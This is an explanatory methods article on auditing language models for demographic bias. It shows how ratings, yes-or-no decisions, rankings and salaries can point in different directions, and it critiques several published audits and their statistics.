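One group can have a higher mean rating than another but a lower selection rate. In an invented example, a model rates half of group A's candidates 3 and half 4, and rates 60% of group B's candidates 3 and 40% 5. Group B has the higher mean, 3.8 against 3.5, but if candidates rated 4 or above are selected, group A has the higher selection rate, 50% against 40%.

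| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.5 | 3.8 | +0.3 |
| Rated 3 or above | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Rated 4 or above | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Rated 5 | 0% | 40% | +40 points |

An auditor who compares mean ratings can report an advantage for group B even when an employer who interviews everyone rated 4 or above would select fewer of group B's candidates than group A's.

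The two results are connected. On a scale from 1 to 5,

mean rating = 1 + Σ (share of candidates rated t or above), for t = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The difference between the means is therefore the sum of the differences in selection rates at every possible cut-off: 0 + 0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. The mean gives each cut-off equal weight, including those that no employer would use. If group B's selection rate were at least as high as group A's at every cut-off, its mean could not be lower. A reversal can therefore occur only if each group has the higher selection rate at some cut-offs, which an auditor can check by tabulating the rates.

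The comparison of means also depends on how much better each rating is than the one below it. Suppose the employer considers a 5 only slightly better than a 4 and counts it as 4.2. Group B's mean then falls to 3.48, just below group A's 3.5. The selection rates stay the same because the order of the ratings has not changed.

US employment rules use selection rates. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of automated hiring tools to report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the federal "four-fifths" guideline, a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign. With a cut-off of 4, group B's ratio is 40/50, or exactly 80%. With a cut-off of 5, the employer selects nobody from group A, so its ratio is zero.

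### Ratings of real teaching applications

In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They turned the 1–5 hiring ratings into decisions at three cut-offs. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal.

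This part of their work compared real people with different qualifications, so it does not show that the model responded to race. The estimates were also imprecise, and chance may explain why the gap changed direction. The ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale. According to the printed figures, 57% of applicants received a 4 and none received a 1, but the shares add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong.

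Their name-substitution audit removed the differences in qualifications. It covered eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. It found moderate advantages for women and minority applicants, but these are differences in mean rating, measured in standard deviations, and cannot show how many more applicants would pass.

As a rough illustration, the printed shares, scaled down to add up to 100%, imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 rating points. An advantage of 0.1 standard deviations is then 0.08 points, equivalent to 8 applicants in 100 each gaining one point. The share passing a cut-off of 4 would rise by 8 percentage points if all eight moved from 3 to 4, but would stay the same if they all moved from 4 to 5.

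### Scores and shortlists for 210 résumés

Researchers can compare answer formats directly by asking a model about the same files in several ways. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this for hiring. They started with 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and generated one résumé for each that met all the job's requirements. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing evidence of one to three required qualifications or adding evidence of one to three preferred ones. This gave 210 résumés in total.

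They tested four open-weight models with six answer formats:

- a decision to shortlist or reject
- a suitability rating from 1 to 5
- a suitability score from 0 to 100
- a rubric, in which the model marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four résumés

Each model evaluated every résumé 20 times at temperature zero. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average answer moved in the expected direction after the largest changes. For shortlist decisions, the average answer is how often the model shortlisted the résumé.

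| Model | Three requirements removed: shortlist | 1–5 rating | 0–100 score | Three preferred qualifications added: shortlist | 1–5 rating | 0–100 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The 0–100 scores detected the most changes, partly because a movement of any size counted as a detection. If scores varied at random and never tied, they would move in the expected direction for about 7 of the 14 jobs by chance, whereas a shortlist decision that never changed would produce no detections. But chance would very rarely produce 13 or 14 out of 14. Smaller edits gave less consistent results. When Roy and colleagues removed a single requirement, DeepSeek's 1–5 rating moved in the expected direction for 13 jobs and its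 0–100 score for only 11.

An unchanged shortlist decision can be correct. The original résumés already met every requirement, so a model that would shortlist them had no reason to change its decision when preferred qualifications were added. Removing three required qualifications did give such a model a reason, but Nemotron's shortlist decisions responded in only two jobs.

The other formats had weaknesses too. On the rubric, MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing requirements, while DeepSeek detected 87%. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first.

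### The cut-off a model does not state

Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut-off score that best matched each model's own shortlist decisions. They tried rules of the form "shortlist if the score is at least t" and chose the t with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of shortlisted cases that score at least t and the share of rejected cases that score below t.

| Model | Best-matching cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
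|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

MiniMax and Nemotron therefore usually shortlist a candidate they score at 60, while DeepSeek and GPT-OSS usually reject one. An employer who replaced one model with another and kept a cut-off of 60 could end up with a much longer or shorter shortlist. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, even the best single cut-off gets about a fifth of decisions wrong by this measure, so an auditor can't assume that these models decide by forming a score and comparing it with a fixed number.

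For the software engineering job, MiniMax's average score was 72.0 for the original résumé, 59.5 with three requirements removed and 81.2 with three preferred qualifications added. It shortlisted every version every time. These decisions are consistent with the scores, because all three averages are above 53. But an employer with a cut-off of 70 would reject the weakened résumé even though the model shortlisted it.

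These cut-offs describe how one output matches another, but they do not show that either is a good guide to who should get the job.

### Names in the same audit

Roy and colleagues then added Indian names to the résumés. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection in India, with other surnames. They found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and the models' scores or shortlist decisions.

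Individual scores could still differ widely. When the software engineering résumé lacked two requirements, GPT-OSS gave 55 to Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected category, and 78 to Pooja Duraisamy. On a legal résumé, Nemotron favoured the name associated with a protected group, giving Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after seeing the results, and anyone who searches thousands of scores for large gaps will find some. The examples show that scores can be unstable, but are not evidence of a preference for either group. The numbers 55, 78 and 85 each appear in the printed examples for both GPT-OSS and Nemotron. Models may tend to give certain scores that are not round, but a few selected examples are not enough to establish this.

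A second test used 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the US. Roy and colleagues compared the scores for every pair of the ten combinations of group and gender and found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron. On the orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 for names associated with Hispanic men and 85 for names associated with South Asian women. Their summary that the models showed "little or no bias" fits the other three models better than it fits Nemotron.

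The study has other limits. A language model wrote the résumés, each job had only one original, and nobody checked whether high scores predict good performance at work. Fifteen experts reviewed the edits, and about 80% of their 186 judgements agreed with the intended order of the résumés, so some changes that a model "missed" may have been debatable. The study shows that scores detect changes in qualifications better than shortlist decisions do, but the effects of surname were too weak to test directly whether scores also detect the effect of a name better.

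### Moral ratings at the ends of the scale

Ratings of moral dilemmas often reach the lowest or highest point on the scale. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it is acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They made 50 requests for each question. GPT-4 gave harassing a man an average rating of 3.34 and rated harassing a woman 1 every time. The gap is 2.34 points, but it might have been larger if the scale had allowed GPT-4 to disagree more strongly about the woman.

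They asked similar questions about abuse and torture 20 times each. They mention one missing reply, about abusing a woman, and give no rule for handling it. They probably dropped a reply about torturing a man as well, because the average they print for that condition, 4.737, equals 90/19 and cannot come from 20 whole-number ratings. One or two missing replies could hardly change their main result, a gap of 3.2 points for abuse.

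The gender gap disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank seven acts by how serious a moral violation each was. In 18 of 20 rankings, GPT-4 rated sacrificing one person as the worst act, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and made no distinction between male and female victims. Fulgu and Capraro conclude that the bias is implicit, meaning it does not appear when the model judges the acts directly. That is plausible, but the ranking task also changed the question by listing male and female victims side by side, which makes unequal treatment easy to notice, and by asking about moral violations in general rather than acts that would prevent a catastrophe.

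In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) put the abuse and torture questions to ten newer models, using the same 1–7 scale and sending each question 50 times. Six of the models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. Three showed no gap because they never varied their answer. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. A constant rating may mean that gender has no influence, or that its influence is too small to move the rating off the end of the scale. The audit mostly used consumer apps, which don't provide the token probabilities needed to settle the question.

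Some averages hide what is almost a yes-or-no answer. For torture, Qwen3.6 averaged 5.08 when the victim was a woman and 6.88 when it was a man. The published averages and standard errors match 34 sevens and 16 ones for the woman, and 49 sevens and a single one for the man. If those were the actual ratings, the model agreed strongly in 68% of replies about the woman and 98% of those about the man, and disagreed strongly in the rest, although an average of 5.08 looks like mild agreement.

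Claude Fable 5 is the opposite case, in which ratings show a gap that yes-or-no decisions would not. It rated torturing a woman 5 ("somewhat agree") every time, while the figures for torturing a man match 45 fives and 5 sixes. The 0.10-point gap is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the model agreed in every reply about either victim.

Bolzoni and Capraro left refused requests as empty cells, arguing that standard deletion "procedures handle missing values appropriately without further adjustment". But every refusal in their data concerned a female victim, which casts doubt on this argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 5 of 50 requests about abusing a woman and 3 of 50 about torturing one. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of 50 about abusing a woman.

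For Gemini, the refusals cannot change the direction of the gap. Its ratings for male victims were all 7, so even if every missing rating had also been 7, the averages for women would still be lower. The refusals could change the direction for Claude Fable 5, whose average for abuse was 4.79 for the woman, from 34 ratings, and 5.06 for the man, from 50. If the 16 missing ratings had all been 1, the woman's average would be 3.58, and if they had all been 7, it would be 5.50. The woman's average minus the man's therefore lies between −1.48 and +0.44. A positive difference seems unlikely, since a model that refuses to rate an act probably does not find it highly acceptable. If the refusals replaced low ratings, the reported gap of 0.27 points is too small.

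### Chosen more often, offered less

A hiring system can produce a shortlist decision, a suitability score and a salary for the same person, and these can favour different groups. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found such a conflict in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 a list of names, said that the candidates had similar education and experience, and asked each model to choose one for a job. When the list had a man's and a woman's name from each of four racial and ethnic groups, GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. The researchers had US employment figures for 30 of these occupations. Women held the majority of jobs in only 15 of the 30, but women's names made up more than half of GPT-3.5's choices in 23 and Llama 3's in 22.

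In another experiment, the models proposed a salary for one candidate at a time, based on biographies with signs of gender removed. Each biography appeared under all 320 first names. In nearly every occupation with a significant difference, the models offered women less than men with the same biography. The exceptions were rapper for both language models, and DJ and model for Llama 3. The gaps averaged 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3, or about $440 and $700 a year on a $60,000 salary.

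The salary result also depended on the information in the prompt. Without biographies, GPT-3.5 showed a significant gender gap in only four of 28 occupations, and offered women more in three of them: attorney, DJ and physician. Llama 3 showed a gap in 12, and offered women less in 11 of them. So changing the prompt can change the direction of a gap even when the outcome measure stays the same.

A model can choose women more often and still offer them lower salaries, because a salary depends on more than suitability and may also reflect what the model has learned about typical pay, including the lower pay of women in many jobs. Suppose that a woman's name raises the model's suitability score by 2 points out of 100, that each point adds $100 to the salary, and that the name separately lowers the salary by $800 because the model associates women with lower pay. The net effect is a salary $600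 lower. A candidate who would score 69 with a man's name would score 71 with a woman's name, passing a cut-off of 70 but receiving a lower offer.

The two experiments differed in task as well as outcome measure. One showed the model a single name, while the other made it choose between candidates described as similar, which left the name as almost the only basis for a decision. The results cannot show which of these differences produced the conflict.

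An auditor should report both effects, because men lose job offers and women lose pay. A combined score would hide both effects if they cancelled out. The measures can also agree, as approvals and interest rates did in Bowen and colleagues' audit of GPT-4 Turbo.

A suitability score and a shortlist decision for the same job are both supposed to reflect how well the candidate fits it, so they are more closely related to each other than either is to a salary. Opposite signs are more surprising between these two measures, but they can occur if the groups' selection rates cross, as in the constructed example, or if the model does not base its decisions on a single cut-off, as seems true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

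## Testing whether two measures really disagree

A rating and a yes-or-no decision can favour different groups, as in the loan example. The model may be treating a name inconsistently, but the conflict can also come from how the audit averages its results, or from chance. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs to know when two measures cannot conflict.

### Why two measures should agree in sign

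Two measures must point the same way if four conditions hold:

- The model has a single underlying score for how favourably it views each applicant.
- Each measure depends only on that score and never falls when the score rises.
- Changing the name moves the score in the same direction in every profile.
- No answers are missing.

Let s_A(i) be the score for profile i under a group A name, and s_B(i) the score under a group B name. For any measure m,

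group contrast = average over all profiles of [m(s_B(i)) − m(s_A(i))].

If group B names lower the score in every profile, no term in this average can be positive, so the contrast is negative or zero on every measure.

The size of a bias can still vary between measures, and it can be zero on one but not on another. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, the decision model Jev abstained on 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so its top answers showed almost no preference, although its probabilities leaned towards the stereotype. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. One newer model favoured founders from elite universities in its decisions to invest rather than in the amounts. A single score could also explain this if the model offers about the same sum whenever it invests.

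Psychologists use similar reasoning in state-trace analysis, a method for finding how many hidden variables underlie two measures. As *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* explains, two measures that each rise with a single hidden variable must also rise with each other. If they don't, there is more than one hidden variable or one of the measures does not rise with the hidden variable. An effect on one task but not on another is much weaker evidence of several variables, and *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring them.

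The direction of an effect matters more than its size because the size depends on the scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* points out that stretching or compressing a scale can remove a difference in size between two effects in the same direction, but cannot remove a reversal, because it keeps the values in the same order.

### Finding the condition that fails

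Comparing the measures one profile at a time narrows down why they disagree. If a single score determines both measures, they can conflict in their averages but not on any individual profile.

That happens when a name helps in some profiles and hurts in others. In the constructed example where log-odds and probability gave opposite average effects, the group B name hurt on the contested file and helped on the easy one. Both measures agreed about each file, but log-odds gave the easy file more weight in the average.

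Missing answers can also create a conflict that exists only in the averages. Suppose the yes-or-no prompt produces the 60 refusals from the 200-profile example, while a rating prompt produces none. Dropping the refusals gives group B an apparent advantage of 4.3 points in approvals, even if its ratings are lower for every profile. Comparing the two measures only on profiles that the model answered under both names and in both formats would remove the conflict.

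If the measures repeatedly conflict on the same profile, the model may be using more than one score. The models Nghiem and colleagues tested chose women more often but offered them lower salaries, and may have scored suitability and typical pay separately.

A measure may also fail to rise with the score. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment (2026)* reports that models answer "yes" too often, both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. A "yes" reflects the model's verdict together with any preference for the word itself or for the option printed first. If a name made a model more agreeable in general, it would raise the share of "yes" answers both to "Should the lender approve this loan?" and to "Should the lender reject it?" An auditor can check for this by asking both questions.

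A model may also apply different standards to the two groups. Suppose it scores an application at 70 under a group A name and 72 under a group B name, but its cut-off for shortlisting is 65 for group A and 75 for group B. The same application then gets a higher score under the group B name but is shortlisted only under the group A name. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes (2025)* includes a test for a related problem, which is whether several outcome measures relate to the underlying variable in the same way in every experimental group. The equivalent in an audit is to estimate, separately for each group, the cut-off that best matches the model's decisions.

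### When only one measure is significant

The most common false alarm is a contrast that is statistically significant on one measure but not on the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. Only the larger estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which chance could easily produce.

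Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles in leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers might have been tempted to compare significance levels this way, and in 79 of those they made the mistake. In about a third of the 79, the correct test would probably have supported the claim anyway.

The correct test is of the interaction, which here is the difference between the group contrasts on the two measures:

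interaction = contrast on measure 1 − contrast on measure 2.

Both contrasts need a common unit, usually the standard deviation of each measure. The standard error of the interaction is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two contrasts. Suppose group B is 0.10 standard deviations behind on ratings and 0.04 behind on decisions, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only the rating gap is significant. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.057 and is not significant. If the auditor used the same profiles and names for both measures and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the difference is significant.

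A reversal requires evidence that one contrast is positive and the other negative. A significant interaction does not establish this, since both contrasts may have the same sign. If the two contrasts are significant in opposite directions, their difference is also significant, because it exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂) and its standard error cannot be larger than SE₁ + SE₂.

### Ratings and rankings of requests for aid

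Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that audits disagree because their formats differ. Of the eight earlier audits listed in a table in the paper, two, including Gaebler and colleagues', found that models favoured women or minorities, four found penalties, and two found mixed results.

Lukk wrote requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, and varied the cause of the need from an unexplained shortage of money to job loss after heavy drinking. Combining these with names from four racial or ethnic groups and two genders gave 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two, four or five, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in the same sets.

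The table shows contrasts with white claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative ranking contrasts mean a lower priority.

| Group | Rating, points | Ranking, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The effects are small. A loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in every fifteen rankings.

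Only the Asian contrasts are significant in opposite directions. For Black claimants, the contrast is significant on one measure but not the other, and Lukk does not report a test of the difference. The Asian result is fragile, because its rating interval barely excludes zero and Lukk reports no correction for testing several groups and tasks. The regression has a random effect for the model but none for the name, so the intervals may be too narrow if particular names draw unusual responses.

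The comparison also had models rate requests one at a time but rank them side by side, so the reversal could come from asking for a rank or from showing several claimants together. Neither difference can explain most of the conflict in Lukk's table, because the four audits that found penalties and the two that found advantages all showed the model one person at a time, and none used rankings.

Missing answers probably did not cause the reversal. No model refused, and 96.7% of the ranking responses were usable. Nearly all the failures were ties, which the software rejected because the prompt asked for an order. When Lukk counted each tie as a difference of zero, the Asian penalty changed only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. Treating a tie as a parse failure could matter more in other audits, since a tie can mean that the model gave two applicants equal priority.

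When sets contained the same request under different names, the median model divided the money equally every time, although Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of the sets that varied race. When Lukk disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story, the median model divided the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that audits that use identical requests understate disparities.

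That may be true, but these averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation increases them as well. Different stories give a model more reasons to vary its payments, and some of the increase may come from that. A comparison group with varied stories but names from only one racial group would show how much.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran published a test of whether the reversal occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, which Lukk did not, and included a comparison group of the kind just described.

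The audit's primary test, chosen before data collection, was whether the contrast between Black and white applicants in hiring changed direction between ratings and rankings. The interaction was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. The plan also included 36 contrasts across three domains, four groups and three formats. With that many tests at the 5% level, about two would be significant on average even if names had no effect.

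They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/36. A result survives if its p-value, or any larger one, is at or below its own threshold. None of the 36 did. The closest may have been the rating advantage for Black applicants in lending, +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). Its interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, but it would need 0.0014 or less to survive alone. The hiring advantage was similar in size, at +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092). Vohra and Ravikiran are right not to describe these advantages as zero.

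The interaction test could not rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported. When scaled by the spread of Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings and ranks, Lukk's two Asian contrasts differ by about 0.10 standard deviations, well inside the interval for the primary test. In addition, the primary test concerned Black applicants, for whom Lukk found a rating advantage but no ranking penalty.

### How small an effect the audit could detect

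A null result is informative only if the audit could have found an effect large enough to matter. One way to describe this is the detection floor, the smallest true effect that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting:

detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The table compares these floors with the effects Lukk had published.

| | Rating, points | Ranking, positions |
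|---|---|---|
| Lukk's published effect | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| Floor in hiring | 0.064 | 0.251 |
| Floor in hiring, with extra rankings | – | 0.074 |
| Floor in lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Floor in triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

The original ranking tests would probably have missed an effect of 0.067 positions in any domain. After seeing the first hiring result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more sets of rankings, which they disclose and analyse separately.

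An auditor can use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, called the equivalence margin. The auditor tests against two possibilities: that the effect is at or above the positive margin, and that it is at or below the negative one. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as equivalence margins. With the extra data, the hiring ranking contrast for Black applicants was +0.008 positions, and the equivalence test bounded it within 0.052 positions in either direction. The hiring rating contrast was at most 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. A contrast can therefore be distinguishable from zero and still be smaller than the margin.

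However, Lukk's ranking margin came from Asian claimants, while the precise hiring result compares Black and white applicants. That result excludes a penalty of that size for Black applicants, but not for Asian applicants. An earlier estimate is also a poor guide to what matters in practice, since some employers might consider even a gap of 0.084 rating points important.

An auditor can also plant a disparity, by adding a known penalty or advantage to the data, and test whether the analysis recovers it. In the triage rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50 and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, they estimated 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The analysis could detect large disparities, but not reliably those of the size in dispute. This check also cannot show whether the models associated the names with the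 intended groups, because the disparity is added to finished rankings.

### A gap created by different applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a large false contrast in their own data. They repeated the hiring ratings with two reworded instructions to check whether wording mattered. With one of the reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations.

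The schedule for assigning names had caused the gap. It cycled through the applications and the name pairs, and the lengths of the two cycles shared a common factor, so each application was paired with only some of the names. Black names ended up on weaker applications. The applications given Black names in this test had averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, and those given white names had averaged 3.39.

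When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording changed the racial contrast by −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number of names from each group, and again found almost no effect (+0.01).

The significance mistake is also easy to make in another of their comparisons. When they let two models reason before rating, the Black–white contrast in hiring fell from +0.075 (0.012 to 0.138) to +0.009 (−0.071 to 0.088). They write that reasoning reduces the contrast, though they call the comparison exploratory. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.066 has a standard error of about 0.052, so chance could explain it.

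### Weighing the two audits

The audits used different models, and requests for charity differ from job applications, so the results do not directly contradict each other. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's aid requests, they found a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants. Both estimates have the same direction as Lukk's results, which suggests that the aid requests may contribute to the reversal. But both intervals include zero, so the results are also compatible with no effect.

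The ranking tasks also differed. Lukk's models had to rank claimants even if they would otherwise have treated them as equal, so a weak association with a name could decide the order. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that this may have caused part of the reversal. Their own rankings may also have been less sensitive to names because, in the sets they used to estimate racial contrasts, each of the four applications came from a different level of quality. A small preference for a name cannot change the order if one application is clearly stronger than the next, just as it cannot change a decision far from the cut-off. Lukk's stories were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so names could affect their order more easily.

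They also reached different conclusions about equal treatment. Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the need varied. But the cause of a need is a plausible reason to pay someone more. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, varying only a hobby or neighbourhood, and found that the models tied every application, just as they did when only race varied. The models also described these comparisons as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the experiment can't show whether they were responding to identical content or to being tested.

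The audits provide reasonable evidence of a small rating advantage for Black applicants in some settings, but much weaker evidence that rankings reverse it. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is firm evidence against a rating effect of the size Lukk reported, in all three domains, and against a ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring. It does not rule out a ranking penalty in lending or triage as large as the one Lukk found.

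### What to fix before collecting data

An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can report whichever contrast looks most convincing. The primary measure should therefore be the outcome the model's user will act on. For a lender that follows the model's yes-or-no answers, that is the approval rate at the lender's own threshold. For an employer that interviews the five highest-ranked applicants, it is the share of each group that reaches the top five. Other measures remain useful as secondary results, especially if a newer model might show the preference in another form, as happened in Facchini's investment audit.

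The rule for non-answers should cover ties, ranges and "can't tell" as well as refusals, and should specify whether to count retries. The auditor should also fix the set of answer options. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* describes an audit of Jev that found no demographic effect and attributed this partly to a "don't know" option. It also describes a study in which removing the option to abstain led to confident stereotyped answers. If some answers will still be missing, the auditor can decide in advance to report bounds on the contrast.

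Each profile should appear under every group's names equally often in every format. The auditor can check this before querying the model by comparing the average quality of the profiles assigned to each group. The formats should also run during the same period, in random order. Facchini found that one model's preference for elite founders shrank to about four-fifths of its original size after a year, although the model's name had not changed. If an auditor collected ratings before such a change and decisions after it, the change would look like a disagreement between measures.

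An auditor who wants to claim that two measures disagree should plan an interaction test and a sample large enough for it. If two contrasts are independent and equally precise, detecting a given difference between them takes twice as many requests per format as detecting a single contrast of the same size. Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test had a standard error of about 0.08, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take roughly five times as much data.

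An auditor who wants to claim that the measures agree needs more than a non-significant interaction. The plan also needs to set an equivalence margin for the difference, based on the smallest disagreement that would matter to the lender or employer.
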